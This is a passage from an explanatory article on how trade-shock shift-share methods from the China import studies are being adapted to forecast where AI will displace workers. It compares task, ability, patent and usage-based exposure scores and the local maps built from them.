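# Using trade shock methods to forecast where AI will displace workers

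## How trade research measured local shocks

A trade shock is a large, fairly sudden change in a country's imports or exports. The one economists have studied most closely is the growth of American imports from China, from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, measured in 2007 dollars. Chinese goods competed with some American products far more than with others, and the factories that made the most affected products were concentrated in particular towns. Researchers combined each area's mix of jobs with the national change in imports in each industry to estimate the area's exposure, then checked whether more exposed areas lost more jobs.

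Several research groups now use similar calculations to forecast where artificial intelligence will displace workers. They can easily adapt the method by replacing industries with occupations and import growth with a measure of what AI can do. It is less clear that the results also apply to AI. Chinese exports hit factory work, while current AI systems mostly do office work, which is concentrated in large metropolitan areas. The trade economists were also measuring a shock that had already happened, not forecasting one.

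Around 2000, most trade economists believed that workers who lost their jobs to imports could readily move to other regions, according to *The China Shock*, a research review by Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2016). They expected any harm to reach low-skilled workers across the whole country through lower wages. If they had been right, comparing regions would have shown almost no local job losses.

### Why places, and which places

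It is hard to identify causes from national figures because they provide only one observation a year, and many other things change at the same time. Comparing industries gives researchers more observations. The 2016 review reports an analysis by Acemoglu and colleagues that compared 392 manufacturing industries and found that each extra percentage point of Chinese import penetration lowered an industry's employment by about 1.3%.

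Changes in an industry's employment can overstate or understate the harm to workers, though. If a furniture plant lays off a worker who then finds a job at a nearby warehouse, the furniture industry shrinks but nobody ends up out of work. If the plant's closure takes customers away from the local diner, the damage is larger than the furniture figures suggest. *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) gives these spillovers between industries as the reason for studying places. Spillovers between places are probably smaller, so an area's total employment captures most of a plant closure's good and bad effects.

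Comparing local areas works only if most people stay where they are. If everyone who lost a job moved away at once, employment rates would even out across the country and a local comparison would not show the harm. Earlier research had found that Americans move slowly after local job losses, and that people without a college education, who held a large share of factory jobs, move least.

The areas in these studies are commuting zones, groups of counties within which most residents both live and work. Researchers at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) developed them in the 1980s, and the USDA Economic Research Service's *Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas* explains the procedure. For each pair of counties, the researchers added up the commuters in both directions and divided the total by the smaller county's workforce. They joined the pair with the strongest link, treated it as one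 unit, and repeated the process until the remaining links were too weak to count. The stopping point is a matter of judgement, and the agency admits that nobody ever defined "labour market" precisely.

The trade studies use the 741 commuting zones that Tolbert and Sizer (1996) drew from the 1990 census in *U.S. Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas*. They wanted a map that included rural America, which metropolitan areas leave out. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, 61% of counties still fall outside the official metropolitan and micropolitan areas. Commuting patterns change, and the agency's *2020 Commuting Zones* has 598 zones, so a commuting zone in a recent AI forecast may not cover the same area as the zone of the same name in a trade paper.

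### The shift-share formula

Economists call the local exposure figure a shift-share measure. In its general form it is one line:

z_i = Σ_k s_ik g_k

Here i stands for an area and k for an industry. The share, s_ik, is the fraction of area i's employment in industry k, measured before the shock. The shift, g_k, is the national change in industry k, which is the same for every area. The symbol Σ_k means "add up over all industries", and the result, z_i, is area i's exposure.

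If furniture imports from China rose by $10 billion and 500,000 Americans made furniture, the shift would be $20,000 per furniture worker. An area with 5% of its jobs in furniture would have an exposure of $1,000 per worker from that industry, and an area with 1% would have $200. An area's total exposure is the sum of these amounts across furniture, toys, shoes and every other industry.

The shifts in the formula are national, so all differences between places come from the shares. In the trade case the shares are incomplete, meaning that they sum to less than one, because Chinese goods competed only with manufacturing. Jobs in restaurants and hospitals count toward total local employment but add nothing to the sum.

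### The China study, step by step

*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) made the approach famous. It covers the 722 commuting zones of the mainland United States over two periods, 1990 to 2000 and 2000 to 2007. It rescales changes in the shorter period to a ten-year rate and stacks the two periods, for a total of 1,444 observations.

For each zone they calculated the growth in Chinese imports per worker:

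exposure_i = Σ_j (L_ij / L_i) × (ΔM_j / L_j)

L_ij is the number of people in zone i who work in industry j, L_i is the zone's total employment, L_j is the industry's national employment, and ΔM_j is the growth in American imports from China in that industry. The first bracket is the share and the second is the shift. There were 397 manufacturing industries. The formula assigns imports to the zones that made competing goods, so a zone's exposure can rise even if no Chinese goods arrive there.

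In the median zone, exposure grew by $890 per worker in the 1990s and by $2,110, at a ten-year rate, after 2000. Among the 40 most populous zones, exposure grew most in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, in both periods, followed by Providence, Rhode Island. It grew least in Washington, New Orleans and Orlando. The total amount of manufacturing in a zone explained less than a quarter of the variation, and the kinds of goods made there mattered more.

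Imports from China can grow because Chinese producers get better or cheaper, or because Americans want more of a product. If Americans start buying far more computers, imports of computers rise and so may jobs in American computer factories. A simple regression would then make imports look harmless. To avoid this problem, Autor and colleagues used an instrument, a variable that moves the treatment (here, import exposure) but is unrelated to other causes of the outcome. They recalculated every zone's exposure using Chinese exports to eight other rich countries (Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland) instead of exports to the United States. A change in American tastes or an American productivity slump should have little effect on what Spain buys from China, but a Chinese industry that has become more competitive will sell more in all nine countries.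 Import growth across industries was very similar in the United States and the other eight countries combined, with a correlation of 0.92.

The instrument also uses employment shares from ten years earlier, in case firms and workers had already begun to adjust to the competition they expected.

Estimation then takes two stages. In the first, the authors predicted each zone's actual exposure from the instrument and a set of control variables. With all the controls in place, an extra $1,000 per worker in the other-country measure went with about $630 more in actual American exposure. In the second stage they regressed the change in local employment on the predicted exposure:

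change in employment_i = γ + β × predicted exposure_i + controls + error

The coefficient of interest is β. A separate γ for each period accounts for changes that affected all zones equally. The controls include a zone's initial manufacturing share, its education levels, foreign-born population, share of women in work, share of routine jobs and region.

The table gives the main results as changes over a decade, in percentage points of the working-age population, associated with an extra $1,000 of import exposure per worker. "College" covers anyone who completed some education after high school.

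| Share of working-age people | All | College | No college |
|---|---|---|---|
| In manufacturing jobs | −0.60 | −0.59 | −0.58 |
| In other jobs | −0.18 | +0.17 | −0.53 |
| In any job | −0.77 | −0.42 | −1.11 |
| Unemployed | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.28 |
| Outside the labour force | +0.55 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

Between 2000 and 2007, zones at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure differed by roughly $1,000 per worker. These are therefore differences between fairly ordinary places, and they are large for a measure that changes slowly. Nationally, the share of the working-age population employed in manufacturing fell from 12.6% to 8.4% between 1991 and 2007.

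Laid-off factory workers neither found jobs with other local employers nor moved away to any visible extent, although the old consensus predicted they would do one or the other. Employment outside manufacturing fell slightly, though the overall change is not statistically significant. With full controls, the working-age population did not shrink measurably, but that estimate is imprecise. Average weekly earnings fell by about 0.8% per $1,000 of exposure, with the decline coming outside manufacturing. Most of those who lost work stopped looking for it, and the 2016 review found local employment still depressed at least a decade after the shock began.

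Without the instrument, the coefficient for manufacturing is −0.17 instead of −0.60. The authors attribute part of that gap to errors in measuring local employment and the rest to the demand problem.

### If the industries were declining anyway

Using other countries' imports accounts for changes in demand specific to the United States, but not for a decline that all rich countries shared. If new machinery was already shrinking labour-intensive manufacturing everywhere and China filled the gap, imports would rise in Germany and Japan as well as in America. The instrument would rise with them, and the regression would attribute to China job losses caused by machines. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. They argue that Chinese exports grew mainly because of reform and very fast productivity growth inside China. They also found that the zones later exposed to Chinese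 imports had not, on the whole, been losing factory jobs faster than others in the 1970s and 1980s.

The incomplete shares cause a simpler version of this problem. A zone with a lot of manufacturing of any kind tends to score higher on the measure, and American manufacturing was losing jobs for many reasons besides trade. With a control for the total manufacturing share, the regression compares zones with similar amounts of manufacturing but different products. Adding that control changed the study's first estimate for manufacturing employment from −0.75 to −0.61. Borusyak and colleagues argue that the control should also use the same ten-year-old shares as the instrument and allow manufacturing to decline at a different rate in each period. With those changes the effects are smaller, especially for total employment. The loss of factory jobs is therefore the firmer of the two headline findings,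 and the −0.77 estimate for total employment probably overstates the loss.

Even a perfect version of this regression would estimate only a relative effect, the difference in outcomes between more and less exposed areas. If cheap Chinese goods had created the same number of extra jobs per head in every zone, γ would have absorbed them and β would not have changed. Autor and colleagues did estimate a national figure, about 1.5 million fewer manufacturing workers by 2007, but they had to assume that imports lowered national employment and did not merely shift jobs between places. More than a decade later, Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) still described the scale of the job losses from Chinese imports as a matter of debate.

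### From measuring a shock to forecasting one

Autor and colleagues knew ΔM_j. Customs records had it, industry by industry, before they ran a single regression. A forecaster has to do without. Written as a formula, a local forecast looks like this:

predicted change_i = β × Σ_k s_ik ĝ_k

The hat on g marks a prediction. The forecast needs the local shares, a prediction of the shifts, and a response coefficient β that still holds for the new shock. For AI, economists have only the shares. Statistical agencies count jobs by occupation and area, so economists can tell whether Hartford has more insurance clerks than Fresno, although data for small areas have sampling error and some gaps.

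Trade research does not supply a coefficient that can be applied to AI. The trade estimate is in percentage points per $1,000 of imports per worker, and there is no way to convert the use of a chatbot that drafts letters into dollars of imports. One variant in the 2013 paper comes closer to a usable unit because it measures imports by the labour that went into them. In that variant, net imports embodying the work of one American displaced about 0.8 manufacturing workers. Counting the hours of work an AI system could do would not give an equivalent measure, because an imported chair replaces a whole American chair, but an accountant still has work left when a system does half of the tasks, and may take on more clients.

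The workers exposed to AI also differ from those exposed to Chinese imports. In the table, employment outside manufacturing did not fall for college-educated workers, while for workers without college it fell about as much as employment in manufacturing. Workers with more education also move more readily. Many of the office workers whose tasks AI can do have degrees, so the same initial loss might reduce local employment less than it did in a furniture town, or its effects might appear somewhere else. The size of that difference can't be estimated from the China data.

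The China case is a useful warning about forecasting the shifts, because few people foresaw China's growth. In their 2016 review, Autor and colleagues recall that in June 1989 the *Wall Street Journal* listed Bangladesh, Thailand and Zimbabwe among the countries it expected to lead in growth over the next 25 years, and China among those it expected to lag. They consider the scepticism about China reasonable, given that month's events in Beijing.

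A forecaster in 1990 who knew that China was about to become the world's leading manufacturer, with an advantage in cheap labour, would have predicted losses in clothing, footwear and furniture, and would have been partly right. But competition varied widely within the clothing, textiles and leather sector. Imports of women's non-athletic footwear grew by about as much as Americans had originally spent on such shoes, while makers of coated fabrics faced almost no new competition. Across manufacturing, differences between ten broad sectors explain only 17% of the variation in how much Chinese competition industries came to face. Knowing China's general strengths would have left most of the variation between industries unexplained, and local forecasts depend on that variation because towns specialise in particular industries.

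By 2000, a forecaster could have done better by using data from the first decade, because the ranking of zones was fairly stable from one period to the next. Those data would have put San Jose and Providence at the top of the list for the second period, but they would have misplaced Pittsburgh, which rose from 32nd of the 40 largest zones to sixth. Early evidence of where a shock is landing seems to be more useful than reasoning about where it ought to land, but forecasts based on it can still be wrong.

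If β is the same everywhere, its size does not affect the ranking of areas, so a forecaster can rank them by risk using only the shares and the relative sizes of the shifts. To predict how many jobs an area will lose, she also needs β and the effects common to all areas.

### Exposure, adoption and displacement

Most AI forecasts use a score for each occupation in place of the unknown shifts. The score is easy to misread, partly because "exposure" means something different in AI research than in trade research. In the China studies, a zone's exposure was a quantity of goods that had actually entered the country. In AI research, exposure is how much of a job's or an area's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. Adoption is the actual use of AI by firms or workers, and displacement is the loss of employment that AI causes by taking over work.

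If software can do 60% of a bookkeeper's tasks, her job is highly exposed, whether or not her employer knows about the software. Adoption occurs when the firm buys it and she starts to use it. Displacement occurs if the firm then cuts its bookkeepers from two to one. The firm could also keep both and have them chase late payments. Exposure can stay fixed for years while adoption rises, and the same rate of adoption can lead to different amounts of displacement.

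Researchers who build exposure scores caution against reading them as predictions of job loss. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, stress that only some of the changes AI brings to people's tasks will end in job loss. Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* treats exposure as a signal of where effects are likely to appear first. The same caution applies to a well-known older measure of which American jobs could move abroad. It classed about a quarter of them as vulnerable, but Anthropic notes that most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade later.

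A forecast that plugs exposure scores into the shift-share formula therefore assumes that adoption will follow exposure, and that displacement will follow adoption, in about the same proportion in every occupation. Trade economists did not have to make either assumption, and small changes in either change the forecast a lot. In *AI versus the China Shock*, from the Washington policy group EIG, the share of workers at risk of losing a job depends on the cut-off. It is less than 1% of the workforce if the report counts only occupations in which AI can replace 90% of tasks, and about one worker in four if half the tasks are enough. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, from Digital Planet, a research programme at Tufts University, goes further and estimates vulnerable jobs area by area. Its central national estimate is 9.3 million, with a range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million depending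 on the speed of adoption. The local shares are the same at both ends of that range.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and find no widespread displacement across the economy. But employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. The 19% is a relative effect, like the coefficients in the China study, but it compares occupations rather than commuting zones. A young graduate who cannot find a first job in one occupation may take one in another, in the same city or a different one. Using the gap to forecast displacement in a particular commuting zone requires the zone's employment shares and a choice of which exposure score to multiply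 them by.

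## Choosing an AI exposure score and computing it for each area

In most AI forecasts, k in the shift-share formula stands for occupations, and an exposure score replaces import growth. Import growth can be taken from customs records, but researchers have had to build exposure scores themselves, using task descriptions, human abilities, patents and chatbot logs.

Nearly all AI exposure scores start from O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It describes about a thousand occupations by their tasks and the abilities they require. One task listed for gambling cage workers is "Cash checks and process credit card advances for patrons."

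### Scores from tasks, abilities and patents

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, made the scores that most later work relies on. For each of 19,265 O*NET tasks, they asked whether a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs without lowering the quality. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot alone could save that much time. It is tool-dependent if the saving would require additional software built on top of the model. All other tasks are unexposed. People who already reviewed model outputs for OpenAI did much of the human rating, and GPT-4 separately rated every task.

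An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting twice as much as supplementary ones. A directly exposed task counts as 1, and a tool-dependent task counts as 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the version of the score. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are directly exposed and four are tool-dependent, scores 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The paper mostly uses the version that counts tool-dependent tasks as 0.5, which it calls β. This β is unrelated to the response coefficient β in the forecast formula.

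The number of people counted as exposed depends heavily on how much credit the score gives to tool-dependent tasks. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) counted the Americans in occupations that score above 0.5 on the 2023 ratings. They found 5.5 million when these tasks got no credit, 36.2 million when they got half credit and 74.1 million when they got full credit. They argue that no data can settle which is right, because the question is how much a saving that nobody has yet realised should count today.

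Task ratings describe a job as a list of separable tasks, and Eloundou and colleagues concede that their analysis would largely fail if this description did not fit most work. Their raters knew language models well but mostly had not done the jobs they rated.

An older method works from abilities. Felten, Raj and Seamans published its best-known version in 2021, and Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, set out the steps. The researchers start with a list of AI applications, such as language modelling and image generation. People then rate how closely each application relates to each of 52 abilities in O*NET, from written comprehension to manual dexterity. Adding up the ratings for an ability a gives its relatedness to AI, R_a. The score for occupation k is a weighted average:

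score_k = Σ_a w_ak R_a / Σ_a w_ak

The weight w_ak is larger if ability a is important to the occupation and the work demands a high level of it. Researchers usually rescale the scores so that the average occupation gets zero. The rescaled scores can be used to rank occupations, but a score of 1.2 does not correspond to any number of tasks or hours.

A link between an AI application and an ability also doesn't show that AI does the work well enough to use. Legal occupations rank second among 22 job families on the ability-based score. Sartor and colleagues compared this ranking with tests in which experienced workers judged language models' output on real tasks. Legal work ranked only tenth in those tests, because the workers accepted just under half of the legal answers, the lowest rate of any family.

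Michael Webb used patents instead. His method, which *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) summarises as verb-noun matching, compares the wording of AI patents with the wording of job tasks. If many patents describe systems that detect fraud, occupations whose tasks include detecting fraud get a high score. Nobody has to guess what AI can do, and because patents are dated, a forecaster can use only those filed by a given year. However, she has to assume that patents are a good guide to how firms will use AI. That assumption is harder to defend for general-purpose chatbots, which people use for tasks that no patent mentions.

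### Scores from recorded use

Chatbot logs show which tasks people actually bring to AI. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, studied 200,000 anonymised American conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. They used a language model to match each conversation to O*NET's 332 broader work activities, such as responding to customer inquiries, which many occupations share. Their score for occupation k is:

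score_k = Σ_j covered_j × completion_j × scope_j × weight_jk

An activity j counts as covered (1 rather than 0) if it makes up at least 0.05% of use. Completion is the share of conversations in which Copilot finished the job. Scope is the share in which it showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The weight reflects the activity's importance to the occupation. The final score is the average of two scores, one for what users wanted and one for what the AI did.

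Media and communication workers average 0.38 on this measure, and home health aides and nursing assistants average 0.04. The cut-off keeps very popular activities from dominating the scores. Changing the cut-off changes the scores a lot but hardly affects how occupations rank, so the authors advise using the scores for comparisons. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has begun to use these scores in its own AI exposure categories.

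Anthropic tried to measure displacement more closely with its 2026 measure, observed exposure. A task counts only if the 2023 ratings class it as feasible and people use Claude, the company's model, for it often enough at work. It gets full weight where Claude does it outright and half weight where Claude assists a person. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. In computing and mathematical occupations, the 2023 ratings put 94% of the work within reach of a language model, but observed exposure covers only 33%. Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75%. About 30% of workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks and lifeguards.

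BLS projects growth from 2024 to 2034 to be 0.6 points lower in occupations with 10 percentage points more observed exposure. This shows only that two forecasts agree in direction, though Anthropic regards it as partial validation.

The more serious difficulty is that a log reflects who uses a product as well as what the product can do. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) changed only the platform that supplied the scores in an analysis of employment, and the estimated effect changed by a factor of 1.9. Scores from the consumer and business channels of a single vendor even gave effects with opposite signs. Programmers may score high on Claude partly because they like Claude, and an accountant who uses specialised tax software will not appear in any chatbot's logs. These scores are useful as evidence that people already use AI for a task, but a score of zero is much weaker evidence that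 they don't.

### Shifts from industry adoption surveys

Business surveys can supply a shift for each industry, so the calculation takes the same form as in the original trade studies. Statistical agencies, including the US Census Bureau, ask firms whether they use AI. A forecaster can multiply each industry's adoption rate by its share of local jobs and add up the results. She doesn't have to assume that adoption follows exposure, because the surveys measure adoption directly.

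She has to decide what counts as adoption. A firm whose manager drafts emails with a chatbot and a firm that has handed its claims processing to an AI system can both truthfully report using AI. Stricter definitions give much lower figures. Sartor and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yu and colleagues that found AI deeply integrated in only 11% of S&P 500 companies.

An industry's adoption rate also doesn't show which of its workers AI affects. If hospitals used AI for billing but not for nursing, the formula would give a town with a hospital the same exposure whether the billing clerks worked there or at a head office 500 miles away. This is a serious weakness for office work, because firms often separate their offices from the places where they serve customers. Multiplying the adoption rate by an occupation score would help, but would bring back the uncertainty in the scores.

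Firms also choose when to adopt AI. If fast-growing industries adopt it first, high adoption will coincide with job growth, and AI will look harmless. Autor and colleagues faced the same problem with American demand for computers. Adoption figures also exist only once firms have started to use AI, so surveys are better for correcting a forecast than for making the first one.

### How well the scores agree

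Several comparisons from 2025 and 2026 measured how closely the scores agree. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compared task, ability and patent scores for 773 occupations. Mouchel and colleagues compared the 2023 task ratings with Anthropic's measure, and Tomlinson and colleagues compared the same ratings with their own measure. A correlation of 1 would mean that two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

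| Scores compared | Correlation across occupations |
|---|---|
| Task ratings and ability links | 0.86 |
| Task ratings and Copilot use | 0.73 |
| Task ratings and Claude use | 0.64 |
| Task ratings and patent text | −0.03 |
| Ability links and patent text | 0.03 |

The figure for Claude use would probably be lower if the two measures were independent, because Anthropic uses the 2023 ratings to decide which tasks can count.

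Rai gives a reason to discount the 0.86 correlation at the top. Both scores also track a simple index of how much an occupation depends on cognitive abilities (0.85 for the ability links and 0.70 for the task ratings), and both fall steeply as manual abilities become more important. Two measures that mainly separate desk work from manual work will agree even if neither captures much about AI. A map of either score will mostly show where the office jobs are. That may well be the right forecast for language models, but the agreement between the scores is not independent evidence for it.

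Webb's patent score doesn't have this problem, but Rai notes that nobody has established what it measures. Its correlation with task ratings is near zero, so a forecaster who switches from task ratings to patents is making an unrelated forecast.

Past unemployment is a harsher test of exposure scores. In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023) compared the scores with records from state unemployment insurance offices for 2010 to 2020. No single score predicted unemployment risk, but a combination of scores did. The records predate ChatGPT, so the failure of single scores is weak evidence about how well they will predict the effects of language models. The combination's success is also weak evidence, because weights that fit one decade's unemployment may not fit the next.

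### From occupations to areas

After choosing a score, a forecaster computes each area's exposure as a weighted average. As a hypothetical example, areas A and B have the same four groups of jobs. Area A has many professional offices, and area B has more factories.

| Job group | Share in A | Share in B | Language-model score | Older automation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional office | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
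| Clerical | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| In-person service | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Production | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

With the language-model scores, the two areas come out as follows:

A: 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.43

B: 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.34

With scores for older, routine automation, the same shares give the opposite ranking:

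A: 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.32

B: 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.44

Employment in each area is the same in both cases. The areas differ only in that A's share of workers in professional offices is 20 percentage points higher than B's, and its share in production is 20 points lower. A's exposure minus B's is therefore 0.20 times the difference between the professional and production scores, which is 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.15) = 0.09 in the first case and 0.20 × (0.10 − 0.70) = −0.12 in the second. Clerical work scores 0.70 in both cases, but it doesn't affect the ranking because the two areas have the same share of clerks.

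An average is safer than a cut-off for ranking areas. An error that raises every score by 0.10 raises both areas' averages by 0.10 and leaves the ranking unchanged, because the shares add up to one. The same error can change the ranking if the forecaster counts workers above a cut-off, as many published maps do. With a cut-off of 0.50, the language-model scores put 55% of A's workers and 35% of B's in highly exposed occupations. If the score for professional office work were 0.45 instead of 0.60, only clerks would be above the cut-off, and they make up 15% of workers in both areas. A's average would still be higher, at 0.37 compared with 0.31 for B.

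Real calculations involve hundreds of occupations, and the codes in different datasets don't always match. For its map of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), Brookings began with scores for 858 occupations and ended up with 738 codes it could match to local employment data. Small counties often lack reliable figures by occupation, so some researchers use industry data instead. Sartor and colleagues average the occupation scores within each industry nationally, then weight the industry averages by county employment. This method covers over 3,000 counties, but it assumes that an insurance company employs the same mix of people in its head office as in a small-town branch. That assumption will tend to understate AI exposure where the head offices are.

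### Two Brookings maps

Brookings, a Washington research institute, has published forecasts that reverse in the same way as those in the invented example. Its January report on automation, Brookings (2019), used the consultancy McKinsey's estimates of the share of each occupation's current work that demonstrated technology could automate. The estimate was 91% for food preparation workers, 87% for payroll clerks, 38% for computer programmers and 8% for software developers. Occupations that don't require a bachelor's degree averaged 55%, against 24% for those that do. Brookings then multiplied these figures by local employment. The most exposed places on the resulting map were small towns and less educated communities, especially in the South and the industrial Midwest.

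Brookings switched to Eloundou and colleagues' ratings in *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work* (Kinder, Briggs and colleagues, 2024), and soon mapped those too, in *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts*. San Jose was now near the top, with 43% of its workers exposed, compared with 31% in Las Vegas. Toledo, Ohio, and Fort Wayne, Indiana, were also among the less exposed places. The average was 35% in metropolitan areas and 30% elsewhere. Brookings concluded that the pattern looked like the exact opposite of that for earlier automation.

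The percentages on the two maps are not comparable. The 2019 figures are an average share of work that machines could take over. Brookings presents the later figures as the share of workers who could see at least half of their tasks change, although its method note describes something closer to an average. The maps also measure different effects. McKinsey estimated replacement, while Eloundou and colleagues counted any large saving of time, including help for a worker who keeps her job. Some of the reversal may come from this difference in definition rather than from the technology.

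In November 2019, before ChatGPT existed and ten months after the automation report, Brookings published a second report based on Webb's patent scores. It found that AI affected very different occupations from robots and software. Its map was different too, highlighting San Jose, Seattle, Salt Lake City and the corridor from Boston to Washington, along with some metropolitan areas in the Heartland. A mayor who read both reports could have drawn opposite conclusions about her city's risk.

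Sartor and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they score exposure to robots and to AI with the same ability-based method. The two sets of scores rank the 22 job families in almost exactly opposite order, with a correlation of −0.93. In New York City, 58% of workers are in industries with high AI exposure and 62% are in industries with low exposure to robots. So the reversal does not depend on the change of question between the Brookings maps. A forecast for language models could therefore identify the wrong places if robots turn out to displace more people.

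Older automation also affected the big office cities. In 1980, New York, San Francisco and Washington had high shares of routine jobs, largely because they had so many clerks. Brookings found that employment in all three later shifted heavily into low-wage service work.

### How scores age

The 2023 ratings describe an early form of the technology. When Eloundou and colleagues did their labelling, the public could use GPT-3.5 models through ChatGPT but not GPT-4. Since then, AI companies have released agents, which carry out long sequences of steps with a browser and other software. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, which *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) uses as a baseline. In November 2026,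 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

Freelance projects are only a small part of office work, but a rise that fast in 13 months makes the 2023 classes hard to defend. Tasks got half credit as tool-dependent if somebody could build software to speed them up. An agent may now be enough for many of these tasks, which would give them full credit. Scores would rise most in occupations with many such tasks. Yet Lund and colleagues found that policy research published in 2026 still used the 2023 scores.

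Mouchel and colleagues re-rated the tasks with seven AI models, using a rubric written for an agent that can browse the web and use office software. Six of the seven models rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had. But they gave much less credit for software that does not exist yet, and classed only 12% to 24% of tasks as dependent on tools or vision, down from 41% in 2023. In the version of the index tuned to actual Claude use, scores rose from 0.53 to 0.86 for paralegals and from 0.50 to 0.89 for market research analysts, but fell from 0.96 to 0.21 for court reporters. The average occupation's score fell from 0.35 to 0.25.

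The raters had also received news articles, research summaries and facts about each workplace, along with instructions to find the slowest part of the task. Without that material or the tuning to Claude use, the same models gave an average task score of 0.47, well above the 0.35 from 2023, so the updated scores do not show that AI has become less capable. An updated score reflects new technology, new raters and new instructions, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

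Exposure scores depend heavily on which model rates the tasks. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three newer models the original rubric and identical tasks. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and in a test on county data, the estimated effect of AI changed sign depending on the rater. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

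Scores based on recorded use are easier to update, but they also go out of date. Tomlinson and colleagues found that average scores rose during their nine months of data, mainly because people were using Copilot for more kinds of tasks, and they suspect this happened because the pool of users changed. They also note that models have improved dramatically since 2024. Anthropic's measure uses recent usage data but keeps the 2023 filter. If an agent becomes able to do a task that was rated infeasible then, using Claude for that task won't raise the score until Anthropic replaces the filter.

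This instability affects some local forecasts less than others. Lund and colleagues report that newer models rate purely physical and purely linguistic work consistently, and disagree most about supervisors and about jobs that mix desk work with physical work. The prediction that language models will expose an office city more than a factory town therefore holds for most scores and most raters. Comparisons between two office cities are much less reliable. If one has many accountants and the other many paralegals, their ranking may depend on which AI model rated the jobs and in what year.

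## How the clustering of office jobs changes the map

Forecasters tend to put the same places at the top even when they use different exposure scores. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, scored 386 metropolitan areas in 2026. San Jose came first with 59, followed by Seattle (57), Washington (54), San Francisco (53) and Austin (52). The average metro scored 44.

Indeed's researchers rated how far generative AI could change the way people use each of almost 2,900 workplace skills. The ratings run from minimal, where a person still does much of the work, to full transformation, where little or no human involvement remains. For each sector, they calculated the share of skills rated "hybrid" or "full". They then averaged these shares for each metro, weighting each sector by its share of the metro's Indeed job postings in the year to May 2026. San Jose's score means AI could substantially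 transform about 59% of the skills in a typical local posting.

The lowest scores, about 40, went to Homosassa Springs, Florida, and Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, where many postings are in manufacturing, health care and retail. The top ten includes Lexington Park, Maryland, and Huntsville, Alabama, which few people think of as technology centres. Lexington Park has a naval air station that tests military technology, and Huntsville has a lot of aerospace research.

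The metric is a shift-share measure that uses job postings instead of jobs, which is a drawback for forecasting. Sectors with high staff turnover advertise more often, so they get more weight than their employment justifies. The postings also date from a period when AI may already have been affecting hiring. If Seattle firms respond to AI by advertising fewer programming jobs, Seattle's exposure score will fall. Autor and colleagues used employment shares from ten years earlier to avoid this problem.

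In *The political geography of AI exposure*, a Brookings analysis, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) mapped exposure by county using actual employment. Their occupation scores come from Anthropic's data on the use of Claude, with automation again counting twice as much as assistance. They estimate that in the 100 most exposed counties, 14% to 19% of workers are in occupations where people already use AI more to automate work than to assist with it. Highly exposed counties include Manhattan, San Francisco, Santa Clara County in Silicon Valley, King County around Seattle, and Boulder and Broomfield in Colorado. Among states, the figure is 10% to 11% in Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota, and 13% to 17% in places such as Massachusetts, New York, California and the District of Columbia. Of the top 100 counties, 62 chose the Democratic candidate in 2024, which the researchers attribute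 to the kinds of work people do there.

### Why the top places are only slightly above average

EIG found that the ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had about 5.8 times the exposure of the average zone. The next 40 had about 3.2 times the average, and the 50 after that about 2.1 times. The ten zones most exposed to AI had only about 1.2 times the average. The top ten metros in Indeed's scores average about 52, which is also 1.2 times the mean of 44.

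Most of the difference arises because so few workers were exposed to Chinese imports. EIG measured import exposure as the growth in Chinese imports relative to each industry's output between 1991 and 2007. By that measure, 82% of workers had no exposure. Only about 5% worked in industries, such as footwear and toys, where imports grew by at least 15 percentage points of output. A town with a few large factories could easily have many times the national share of such workers.

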